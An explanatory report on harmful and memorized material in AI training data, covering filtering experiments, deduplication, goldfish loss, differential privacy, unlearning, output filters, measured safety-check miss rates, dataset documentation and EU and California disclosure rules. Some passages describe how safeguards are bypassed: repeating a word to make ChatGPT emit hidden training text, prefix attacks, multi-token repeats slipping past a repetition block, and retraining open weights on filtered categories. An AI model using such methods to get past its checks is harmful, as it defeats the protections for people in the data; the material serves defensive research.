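Two experiments suggest that removing all harmful text can backfire. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different selections of it. They then trained all the models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Because even harmless extra training can weaken refusals, they next trained the models on school mathematics problems and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

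The model trained on unfiltered text complied with harmful requests 38.8% of the time. Training on only the safest text raised the rate to 43.8%, which the researchers attribute to the model never having encountered harmful patterns. Adding rewritten versions of harmful pages reduced it to 33.6%. In one example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Dialogues that refuse harmful requests brought the rate down to 25.1%, and texts explaining why such requests are wrong brought it to 20.0%. Tagging harmful passages during training and steering the output away from the tag lowered it to about 8%.

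The five-point rise in compliance with harmful requests from filtering is a fairly small difference between two models. A model could comply with more of these requests and still be less likely to produce harmful material when no one has asked for it.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the stronger case for training on toxic data. They trained models with about one billion weights on a fixed amount of text from C4, adding different amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity, including steering, which shifts the model's internal values away from a direction associated with toxic text, and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

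| Treatment after the first training phase | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| An instruction to avoid toxic text | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Preference training | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

These scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, are for half-sentences from Gehman and colleagues' collection. Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the model trained on clean data, but with every treatment it was less toxic. About 10% toxic data worked best with steering, and larger amounts gave less benefit.

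Li and colleagues explain this through the way a network stores concepts. It has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other:

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other concept j

Each v is a direction of length 1, so the value runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. In a small artificial model, entanglement fell as a concept became more common in the data. If toxicity has a clearer direction, steering can suppress it with less damage to everything else. Consistent with this, simple classifiers detected toxicity more easily in the internal values of the model trained on 4chan.

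The benefit of steering depends on how much damage to the model a developer will accept. Strong steering made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. With medium steering, its loss (a measure of prediction error) was 2.85 and its toxicity was 14.3. The clean model with strong steering had almost the same loss, 2.88, and a toxicity of 13.3, so the 4chan model's advantage disappears on this test. Its advantage remains large on a second test, which uses prompts about minority groups. Preference training also helped the 4chan model far more than the clean model, for nearly the same loss.

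Another possible explanation is that the treatments suppressed the distinctive style of 4chan, the source of nearly all the toxic text, as much as toxicity in general. Toxic text from many sources might be harder to separate from the rest.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that these findings apply to tendencies, not knowledge. A tendency such as writing insults doesn't depend on precise information, so a model can acquire it from many kinds of text, and examples may help it learn what to avoid. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, so filtering them out keeps a model from learning it. They also tested Maini and colleagues' models and found that the filtered ones weren't consistently harder to make harmful through further training. The distinction between tendencies and knowledge is plausible, but it is a hypothesis that reconciles separate experiments, and no single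 experiment compared the two kinds of filtering.

The untreated row of the table matters most for degenerate prompts, because a developer who keeps toxic data relies on later treatment to suppress it, and that treatment can fail. Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word made it reproduce training text that post-training had hidden, and anyone with a base model can use the model before it has been treated. Training on toxic data may therefore make an assistant safer in normal use while making its failures worse.

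### Which prompts the experiments used

| Experiment | Prompts used to test outputs | Empty or neutral? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GLIDE | Requests for explicit or violent pictures | Neither |
| Stability AI, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 | No output test in the announcements | Neither |
| OpenAI, DALL·E 3 | Harmless prompts known to cause suggestive pictures | Partly neutral |
| Gehman and colleagues | No prompt, and half-sentences from web pages | Both |
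| Longpre and colleagues | Toxic and non-toxic half-sentences, and prompts meant to reveal bias | Partly neutral |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology questions and general tests | Neither, for harmful output |
| Maini and colleagues | Harmful requests and openings | Neither |
| Li and colleagues | Half-sentences, and benign and toxic text about minorities | Partly neutral |

Of these results, only those for GPT-2 come from an empty prompt, and that experiment gave a finished model extra training instead of filtering its original data. The evidence that filtering reduces harmful output from degenerate prompts is therefore this one close substitute for filtering, plus the general rule that a model's output reflects its training data. Li and colleagues' untreated models support that rule, since they generally became more toxic as the share of 4chan posts in their training data rose to 20%.

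The missing test would be simple for anyone who already has a filtered and an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues have released such a pair, and a tester could generate text from both models using only the start-of-document token as the prompt. Their filter targeted biology, so the outputs could show whether a filtered subject disappears from unprompted text, but not whether filtering reduces abuse.

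### Whom the filters exclude

Filters also change which people appear in the data. OpenAI's filters for DALL·E 2 made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in captions and "man" only 6% less frequent. When prompted for a chief executive, a GLIDE model trained on unfiltered data produced mostly men, and one trained on filtered data produced almost only men. OpenAI suggests this is because the web shows women in sexual contexts more often than men, and that its classifiers may also have added bias.

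To correct this, OpenAI gave some of the remaining pictures more influence in training. A small classifier estimated whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and each picture received the weight

P(unfiltered | picture) ÷ P(filtered | picture)

A picture with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered dataset gets a weight of 4, as if it occurred four times. This weighting reduced the changes for both words to about 1%. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier, because one that had learned the filter's exact rule would give every remaining picture the same weight and correct nothing. A weak classifier gives extra weight to remaining pictures that resemble the deleted ones. Those probably include harmful pictures that the filter missed, so the correction may undo a little of the filtering.

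Word lists have a similar problem. Dodge and colleagues, cited by Hong and colleagues, found that C4's list was more likely to delete text that mentions marginalised groups.

The similarity filter for CommonPool discards about nine billion pairs. Hong and colleagues inferred people's characteristics from the pictures, captions and source websites. The filter discarded data about LGBTQ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, and it favoured Western countries over others. Some of these groups were already rare in the unfiltered data, and filtering made them rarer. The filter uses CLIP, which has known biases that can enter a dataset this way even if the web pages don't contain them.

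A filter for attractiveness can favour a group that an adult-content filter removes. Taylor and colleagues examined the roughly 625,000 images that LAION's aesthetics program had rated at 6.5 or higher. Captions that mention women appeared in this set more often than chance would predict, and captions that mention men or LGBTQ people appeared less often. "Woman" or "women" occurred in 15,706 captions, compared with 102 for "gay", 20 for "lesbian" and nine for "transgender", including plurals. These counts partly reflect how often people write such captions. The study audited the filter and did not test any generator's output.

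An empty prompt doesn't specify who should appear in a picture, so the people a model generates depend heavily on who remains in the training data after filtering. Filtering can therefore make violent or sexual pictures rarer but also make the people in all the other pictures less varied.

### Why removing known items doesn't remove the ability

An image generator can combine concepts it learned separately. If it learned how wounds look from film stills and how family photographs look from snapshots, it may be able to draw a family photograph with wounded people, even if the dataset contained no such picture. Deleting every real photograph of a crime victim would stop the model from copying one, but the model might still draw a convincing invented victim.

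The same applies to CSAM, which is why Thiel advised keeping explicit material and pictures of children out of the same training set. Stability AI partly followed this approach by trying to remove adult content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, but its announcement contains no test of whether the model could still combine the two categories. Testing this directly is legally dangerous because producing such pictures is a crime in many countries. A researcher could instead study the principle with two harmless categories, training one model on everything, a second on everything except pictures that combine the categories, and a third without one of the categories. Comparing how often each model draws the combination would show how much protection separation provides.

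Separation works only if the filter removes nearly the whole category. In the worked example, 100,000 harmful pictures remain, which may be plenty for a model to learn a broad concept. Bonnaire and colleagues' small models drew new faces after training on about a thousand portraits, although those models had nothing else to learn. The early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce sexual content after OpenAI had tried to filter out the most explicit images. A narrow subject such as weapons-related biology is easier to remove because it depends on details that few documents contain.

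Separating categories is even harder with text, because a hateful sentence can consist of little more than the name of a group and an insult, and a useful language model has to learn both.

Users can also reverse the separation if the model is open. The Decoder reports that Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, thought adding content to a trained model was much easier than removing it, which he considered difficult. This is a good reason to filter before training, but it also means someone with the model's weights can train it further on the missing category.

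## Deduplication, training changes and output checks

Filters leave some harmful material in the training data, so developers also try to limit how much of it a model reproduces. They can remove repeated text (deduplication), change how the model learns, edit the finished model, or check requests and outputs. Researchers have tested deduplication with empty prompts, but have mostly tested the others with prompts that contain training text or invite harm.

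### How deduplication works

Exact-substring removal looks for long passages that occur word for word in more than one document. Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, so Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, joined the whole dataset into one sequence and sorted every position in it alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts copies of a passage side by side, so one pass through the list finds every repeat. For example, the endings "ana" and "anana" of the word "banana" become neighbours because both start with "ana". When two documents shared at least 50 tokens in a row, the researchers deleted the shared passage from one of them.

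This method can miss pages that differ by a word here and there, such as flight adverts that change only the cities. Near-duplicate removal compares whole documents by the five-token sequences they contain:

s = sequences in both documents ÷ sequences in either document

A technique called MinHash estimates s from short fingerprints. With the settings that Lee and colleagues chose, the chance of flagging a pair was

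1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The probability of flagging a pair is about 99.5% when s is 0.8, 30% when s is 0.7 and 0.04% when s is 0.5. A flagged pair counted as duplicates only if a direct comparison also found the two texts more than 80% alike.

After repeated paragraphs were removed from C4, 7.18% of its tokens were still in repeated passages of at least 50 tokens, and one 61-word sentence occurred more than 60,000 times.

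### What it does to unprompted output

Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion weights on three versions of C4 and generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt. They measured the share of tokens that belonged to a copied passage of at least 50 tokens.

| Training data | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
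| Exact repeats removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication cut copying by a factor of 10 to 14 after one pass and 6 to 9 after two. The models predicted ordinary text about as well as before and had less data to process. But attributions often repeat across pages, so removing repeats may leave a text without its credit line.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, help to explain why deduplication has such a large effect. They also generated text without prompts, and found that a passage with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. Over that range, the rate grows roughly with the cube of the number of copies. When they drew a million samples from each of two models that Lee's team had trained, deduplication reduced the number of different 400-character training passages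 in the output from 1,427,212 to 68,090.

Neither study sorted the copied text by harm. Deduplication should help most with abuse that people repost, such as a threatening chain message or someone's leaked address on dozens of sites. It leaves one-off abusive posts in place, which makes them a slightly larger share of the remaining data. If 1% of C4 were abusive and none of that text repeated, deleting the duplicated 7.18% would raise the share to about 1.08%.

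### Why a passage that occurs once can still come out

A model is unlikely to output any particular passage that occurs only once in its training data, but there are many such passages. Suppose a million passages occur ten times each and a billion occur once. The model outputs each repeated passage 1,000 times as often as each single one, but there are 1,000 times as many single ones, so half of all copies would come from text that occurs once. The real share depends on the dataset and may well be lower, since most of the text that Barmina and colleagues found copied without a prompt was duplicated in the training data.

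A model may also see an unduplicated item several times, because developers often train on the same data more than once. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled the rate of copying, whatever the number of duplicates. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that copying also increases with model size. When they used prefix attacks on a sample weighted toward repeated text, the share of passages they could extract rose by 19 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Current models are much larger than those in the deduplication experiments, so they may copy more unduplicated items.

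Some passages that appear to occur only once also have near-copies in the training data. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted ten versions of a passage in training data, with four tokens replaced in each altered version. The model's memory of the passage scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ten exact copies, on a scale where 0.5 means no detectable memory. If the replacements are evenly spread, a search for shared runs of 50 tokens finds nothing to delete. Even removing every exact copy of a text may not stop a model from reproducing it. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which models completed, word for word, texts they had never seen in that exact form.

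### Skipping tokens during training

In ordinary training, the loss is the average prediction error over all tokens. The goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of that average. The model still uses them as context for later tokens, but it isn't trained to predict them, so it has to guess when it reaches one while generating text.

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, show how quickly the guesses add up. If a model gives every token of a memorized passage a probability of 99.9%, it reproduces 256 tokens without an error 77% of the time. Now suppose that training skipped a third of the tokens and the model guesses each of those correctly 95% of the time. For a passage of n tokens, the probability becomes

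0.999^(2n/3) × 0.95^(n/3)

For 256 tokens this is about 1%, but for 16 tokens it is still 75%, down from 98%. The method therefore protects long passages much better than short ones, and an insult or a home address can easily fit in 16 tokens. An address may be safer than this calculation suggests, though, because a skipped house number is harder to guess than an ordinary word.

The software has to skip the same tokens each time a passage occurs, or the model could learn the tokens skipped in one copy from another. Hans and colleagues therefore use the preceding tokens to determine which ones to skip. They acknowledge that the software can still skip different tokens in near-duplicates.

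In the harshest test, a model trained 100 times over on 100 Wikipedia articles memorized 84 of them with the ordinary loss and none when training skipped a quarter of the tokens. Benchmark scores hardly changed, but learning from 20 billion tokens meant processing 26.7 billion. Skipping fewer tokens reduces this extra processing and can still work. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) skipped only 2% of tokens and prevented models with up to 8 billion weights from reproducing long passages they had seen 128 times. *Apertus* (2025) used the method on a model with 70 billion weights. The model's continuations of books planted in its training data were no closer to the originals than unrelated books were. All of these tests prompted the model with the opening of a passage, not with an empty prompt.

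### Limiting the influence of each passage

Differential privacy limits how much any single training item can change the finished model. At each update, the software caps the item's contribution and adds random noise to hide what remains. For two datasets that differ by one item, the guarantee is

P(result with the item) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with one billion weights that was trained this way from the start. Its ε is 2, its δ is about 10⁻¹⁰, and each protected item is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

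Suppose a model trained without a certain abusive post would write it once in a billion attempts. Since e² is about 7.4, training on the post can raise that rate to at most about 7.5 in a billion, counting the randomness of both training and sampling. This limit holds for any prompt, including an empty one, whereas the goldfish loss has no such guarantee.

The guarantee weakens quickly with repetition. VaultGemma's training data could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted as a separate item. For seven copies of the post, ε rises to 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million. Kandpal and colleagues therefore argue that developers still need to deduplicate. The guarantee also doesn't stop a model from learning to write abuse in general, because it hides only what is specific to one item, and thousands of posts can teach the same habit.

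Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and found no exact or near copies, while every earlier Gemma model produced some. This came with a large loss of capability. VaultGemma scored 11% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 at the same size. Overall, it performed about as well as GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

A model trained with differential privacy may also make more false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained an older model further on Wikipedia articles and had it write about the same topics. For articles on AI, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary training and 31.6% after training with differential privacy at an ε of 8. They found that the noise added during private training spreads probability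 over more candidate words, including wrong ones. A private model might therefore copy fewer real biographies but invent more details about real people, which can also do harm.

### Training a model to prefer a paraphrase

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, work on models that have already memorized text. They collected 16,000 passages that a model could continue almost word for word, had another model paraphrase them, and trained the first model to prefer the paraphrases. The loss for each pair is

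−log σ(β × [change in log P(paraphrase) − change in log P(original)])

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the changes count. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the original 100 times less likely but leaves the paraphrase as it was. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49, so training favours that change.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of book passages that the model continued closely fell from 15.6% to 1.6%, and the share of web passages fell from 33.4% to 21.6%. Copying in creative writing fell from 17.3% to 12.9%. But the model's success rate at quoting famous books and poems on request also fell, from 26.5% to 1.5%. A version for assistants largely avoided this loss by adding an instruction that allows or forbids copying. That version still quoted successfully 27.5% of the time when copying was allowed, so the memorized text was evidently still in the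 model. Something that disrupts the assistant's normal behaviour, as the repeated word did in ChatGPT, might cause the model to reproduce it again.

These tests used the openings of passages and ordinary writing tasks. Success on them doesn't guarantee success with an empty prompt, because Barmina and colleagues found that OLMo 3 copied long passages much more often without a prompt than under a prefix attack.

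### Unlearning and refusals

Unlearning changes a finished model to stop it reproducing particular material. In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) compared 17 ways of reducing memorization, 11 of them unlearning methods, mainly on small models with planted sequences. Their best method looks for and removes weights that the model needs for the planted sequences but not for other text. In a small language model, it eliminated randomly altered sequences in about 90 seconds with almost no loss of quality. Further training on the rest of the data also worked but took about an hour. Training only on the unaltered versions of the planted sequences took about five seconds but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. For sequences that followed a trigger, the best method still worked but reduced quality more, while each of the other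 ten unlearning methods left at least 93% of the sequences in place.

Unlearning requires the developer to know what to remove. When Chen and colleagues applied it to a set of books, copying from those books fell to almost nothing, but copying from web pages fell only from 33.4% to about 28%, and copying in creative writing barely changed. Unlearning therefore suits a leaked address that someone has reported, but works poorly for empty prompts because nobody knows in advance which passage will come up. Training on other data doesn't solve this either. Barmina and colleagues found that it only modestly reduced long copies of the original corpus.

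Concept removal is the equivalent for image generators. It aims to stop a model from drawing a whole subject, such as nudity, rather than one particular picture. If it works by changing how the model responds to the subject's name, it may do little when the prompt doesn't name the subject. Researchers mostly test such defences on I2P, whose prompts tend toward harmful content, so the results don't show whether this is the case.

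Refusals have a similar limitation, because post-training teaches an assistant to recognise harmful requests, and an empty prompt isn't one. Post-training still helps by making the assistant likely to ask what the user wants and by reducing copying in general. Chen and colleagues found that a fully post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B continued 19.9% of web passages closely, compared with 33.4% for the base model.

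### Blocking copies as the model writes

An output filter can stop exact copies whatever the prompt. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built one that checks each new token before adding it to the output. If the token would complete a ten-token sequence on a list drawn from the training data, the program chooses another. Because they stored the list in a compact form, the filter sometimes blocks new text by mistake, but it never misses a listed sequence. For an 800-gigabyte dataset, the list took up 1.6 gigabytes when it included only sequences that appeared at least ten times, and would have taken up 40.5 gigabytes with all of them.

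The filter that Ippolito and colleagues designed worked as intended, but near copies still got through. After a blocked token, the model often continued the memorized passage with a spelling mistake, different punctuation or a synonym. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which had a filter for copied code, also produced near copies that differed only in capitals, spacing or small errors. In the worst case, about half of the outputs that Ippolito and colleagues counted as memorized would have passed a filter for exact copies. They warn that this share is uncertain because their measure of similarity is imprecise.

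This objection is especially serious for harmful material. Changing a few words may avoid a copyright problem, but replacing one word of a threat with a synonym leaves it just as threatening. A copy filter is therefore most useful for details that have to be exact, such as phone numbers, provided its list includes text that occurs only once. A check for abuse has to assess what the output means.

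### Measured error rates in an image product

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives error rates for ChatGPT's checks on requests and finished pictures. The model that reviews the pictures also checks everything that goes into the image generator.

OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures and tested the system with them. Another model graded each picture ten times for rule violations.

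| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the request check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by the picture check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

OpenAI emphasises that over 99% of attempts in both modes ended safely, but that figure includes all the pictures that were harmless before any checks. Among the forbidden pictures, about one in 25 got past both checks in instant mode and one in eight in thinking mode. Thinking mode produces fewer forbidden pictures because its model often turns a harmful request into a safe one, but the checks catch a smaller share of the ones it does produce.

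The table also allows a rough estimate for empty prompts. If the request check has nothing to detect, only the picture check is left, and on its own it missed 12.7% of forbidden pictures in instant mode and 23.1% in thinking mode. The share of all outputs that are forbidden and reach the user is then

share of forbidden pictures the model makes × share the picture check misses

If 0.1% of pictures from an empty prompt broke the rules, about 127 in a million would reach users in instant mode. Halving how often the model draws such pictures would halve that number, and so would halving the share of them that the check misses.

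These rates may not apply to empty prompts, because OpenAI designed none of its test prompts to be empty. The system card also doesn't report what share of harmless pictures the checks block. The violent pictures that the BBC reported in June got past this same product's checks, which suggests that the miss rate can be higher for unfamiliar kinds of requests.

### Matching the check to the prompt

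A request check usually looks for signs of harm, which most degenerate prompts lack. It can also look for degeneracy itself, which is often easier to detect.

| Prompt | What a request check can detect | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Names a harmful subject | The subject | Refusal, backed by the output check |
| Asks about a missing photo | The missing file, and any hint about its content | A rule that asks for the file |
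| Repeats one word | The repetition | A limit on repetition, and a model that has memorized little |
| Random characters | That the text has no clear meaning | The model and the output check |
| Empty | That there is no request | A rule that asks what the user wants, or else the model and the output check |

These rules take little effort to apply and don't require anyone to predict what the model would produce, but people can easily get around them by accident. A blank image counts as an attachment, and OpenAI's block on repeated single tokens initially missed repeated sequences of several tokens. The model and the output check must still handle what the rules let through.

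Someone who downloads an open model can run it without these output checks or its chat template. That user's only protection against harmful text from an empty prompt is what the developer did to the training data and weights before release.

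## Dataset documentation and disclosure rules

Someone who downloads an open model depends on what the developer did to the training data, and usually can't check it. Dataset documentation is a written account of where a dataset came from, what it contains and how its makers filtered it. Documentation doesn't remove anything from the dataset, but it may steer a developer away from a bad source, and it gives a person whose address or photograph is in the data somewhere to send a complaint. However, deleting an item from the dataset doesn't change models that have already trained on it.

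### What the formats ask about harmful content

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that training data come with a document like the sheet that lists an electronic component's characteristics and test results. A dataset's creators write it by answering a set of questions. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a format for language datasets. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) wrote the current guide to that format, *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, which concentrates on whose language a dataset contains and who labelled it. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) presented a shorter, structured summary, developed at Google with 12 product and research teams.

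| Format | Harmful content | Filtering | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Whether viewing the data might offend, threaten or cause anxiety, and why | Whether the creators removed items, and how | A contact, a list of errors, and any plans to delete items |
| Data statement | A recommended note on material that could trigger trauma | Recommended technical detail, such as search terms | Planned changes to the dataset or its withdrawal |
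| Data Card | Sensitive personal data and general risks of use | Criteria for including and excluding items | How long users may keep the data and how to delete it |

None of the documentation formats requires creators to report how much harmful content a dataset contains. A creator can fully answer the datasheet's question about offensive material without measuring how much there is, checking whether any of it is illegal or estimating how much a filter missed. The question about withdrawing consent applies only to people who gave it, which excludes nearly everyone in a scraped dataset.

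McMillan-Major and Bender grade their advice by strength, and their note on traumatic material has the weakest grade, which marks it as one good way to proceed among others. But they insist that creators state explicitly when they don't know something. That rule could be valuable here, because a developer learns more from a statement that nobody measured how much abuse got past the filter than from a page that doesn't mention abuse.

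The people who fill in these forms have reasons to leave things out. When Gebru and colleagues tried their datasheet questions on product teams at two US technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if they were grouped in one section. The researchers spread those questions through the datasheet instead, and after advice from lawyers they replaced direct questions about compliance with factual ones.

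Careless answers are also a problem. Pushkarna and colleagues found that teams often wrote "N/A" when they were unsure and copied finished cards for similar datasets, which produced "identical but inaccurate responses". A datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains, as Gebru and colleagues state, so someone has to search the data to find out.

### How tracing tools work

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built Infini-gram, a search engine for text collections of trillions of tokens. It relies on the alphabetical sorting that Lee and colleagues used to find duplicates, which puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. The program finds the first and last occurrences by repeatedly halving the sorted list, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions. Each token needs two bytes, plus five for its place in the list, so an index of 1.4 trillion tokens takes up about 10 terabytes.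 Counting a phrase in it takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

OLMoTrace uses this index to connect a chatbot's answers to its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit. The tool takes the user's prompt and the model's response, highlights the copied stretches in the response, and lists the training documents that contain them alongside it.

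For every position in the response, the program first finds the longest stretch of text starting there that occurs word for word in the training data. One search per position is enough. The program looks up where the rest of the response would belong in the sorted list, and one of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest opening with it. Stretches can't continue past the end of a sentence, so a copied paragraph appears as several matches.

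Most of these stretches are ordinary phrases, so the program scores each one by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens:

score = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

Each f is a token's share of all training tokens. A long stretch of rare words has a very low score, and the program keeps the lowest-scoring stretches, one for every 20 tokens of the response. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each, merges overlapping stretches, and ranks the documents by how well their vocabulary matches the conversation. Searching 4.6 trillion tokens of training data takes about 4.5 seconds for a response of about 450 tokens.

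A match shows that the text was in the training data, but not that the model learned it from the matching document, since a short insult may appear in thousands of documents. In a test on 98 conversations, GPT-4o judged the top-ranked document relevant in only 63% of cases.

Small changes to copied text also make its source harder to find. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, scoring it by the average of 1 ÷ rank, where rank is the true source's position in the results. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method, because each new name breaks a long match into short ones that many documents share. A threat that the model copies with a different victim's name would probably be hard to trace for the same reason.

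### Why tracing needs all the data

A search that finds no match is informative only if the index covers everything the model trained on. An index that holds a random 60% of the training documents misses 40% of passages that occur once, but only about 0.01% (0.4¹⁰) of passages that occur in ten different documents. A partial index therefore works well for licences and other boilerplate but badly for an abusive post or a leaked address that occurs once.

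Barmina and colleagues note that the need for complete, public training data rules out most models with downloadable weights. Computing time is a further obstacle. Indexing the web data behind OLMo 3 took them 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours, or seven to eight years on a single processor.

Images need a different kind of index because two copies of a picture rarely have identical files. Nearest-neighbour search on LAION's datasets served a similar purpose, and it too depended on LAION publishing them.

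### What companies disclose

Outsiders found abuse images through LAION-5B's links because anyone could download the list. Birhane and colleagues call open access a prerequisite for independent audits, and contrast LAION with Google's and OpenAI's private datasets. LAION-400M was an attempt to imitate the private collection OpenAI used to train CLIP. Auditors have examined LAION-400M repeatedly, but they have never had access to OpenAI's collection.

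The published record of harmful training data therefore mostly covers open datasets, but this isn't evidence that closed ones are cleaner. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* describes the LAION case as an extreme example of a wider problem in which AI developers don't have or don't share clear records of what they train on.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which is typical of what companies publish, describes its training data in a single paragraph. The sources are public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers. OpenAI says it filters out some personal information and uses safety classifiers to "prevent or reduce" harmful content, including sexual content involving minors. The card names no dataset and gives no sizes, thresholds or error rates, so readers cannot tell how much harmful material the classifiers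 miss.

OpenAI is much more exact about outputs. From a sample of real conversations, it estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs comply with its harassment policy without other safeguards, which leaves about one violation in 2,100. That figure is useful for understanding ordinary use, but outsiders can't compare it with the amount of harassment in the training data, so they can't tell how much the data filter contributed.

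Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents the change as a decline in transparency, but some of it may be because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the paper behind the scores, lists training data among the subjects on which companies are most opaque, and that finding doesn't depend on the comparison with the previous year.

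### What the EU and California require

The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. Developers whose models were on the market before then have until August 2027. The European Commission's template requires developers to name the large public datasets they used and describe their licensed, scraped, user and synthetic data. For scraped data, they must list the top 10% of web domains by content collected, though small companies can list fewer. A site that contributed a few thousand abusive posts would rarely appear on that list.

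The template also has a field for measures to avoid or remove illegal content. Developers have to describe these measures in general terms, but they don't have to report what they found, how much they removed or how much the filter missed. The field doesn't cover harmful material that is legal, such as most insults and pornography.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also requires most developers to keep technical documentation for regulators, including a description of how they cleaned and filtered their data. The Commission can therefore learn more about a filter than the public can, although the Act doesn't require developers to measure any particular error rate.

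California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since 2022. Developers must post a summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of items, and whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted work. They must also state whether they cleaned or modified the data, and why. The law doesn't require them to disclose harmful content or report how well the cleaning worked. OpenAI's sentence about safety classifiers would probably meet the cleaning requirement, but the rest of its paragraph has too little detail to meet the others.

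Neither law gives outsiders the data itself. An auditor can use a list of domains to choose which sites to examine, but not to trace an output to its source.

### Legal limits on testing for abuse images

A developer testing whether an image generator can produce CSAM faces a legal problem, because a successful test creates an illegal image. In the United Kingdom, it is a crime to make an indecent image of a child, including a computer-generated image that looks like a photograph. US federal law also bans producing and possessing such material. Most developers therefore test indirectly, for example by checking whether the model refuses a request.

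Refusal tests are of little use for degenerate prompts, which contain nothing to refuse. Testing directly, by generating pictures and checking them for abuse, would be illegal without permission and would take a very large number of pictures. Suppose an early Stable Diffusion model produced something resembling a confirmed abuse image as often as those images occurred in LAION-5B, which is once in 5.8 million attempts. A tester would need to generate about 17 million pictures for a 95% chance of seeing one. At six seconds a picture, that would take more than three years on one graphics card. The model could produce such pictures more often by combining separate concepts, but nobody can lawfully measure how much more often without permission.

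In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce CSAM. It also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Authorised testers could measure a model's output directly before release, when the developer can still change the model. The proposal didn't give outsiders access to the training data, so outside testers who found a problem would still need the developer's help to find its source.

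### The case against open data

An open dataset can help people who want to harm others. A list of links may lead to abuse images, and a search tool may turn up a leaked address. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make toxic text and personal information in the training data easier to find. Pushkarna and colleagues warn more generally that too much transparency can expose an AI system to attack. Spammers, for instance, can use a published word list to learn which words to avoid.

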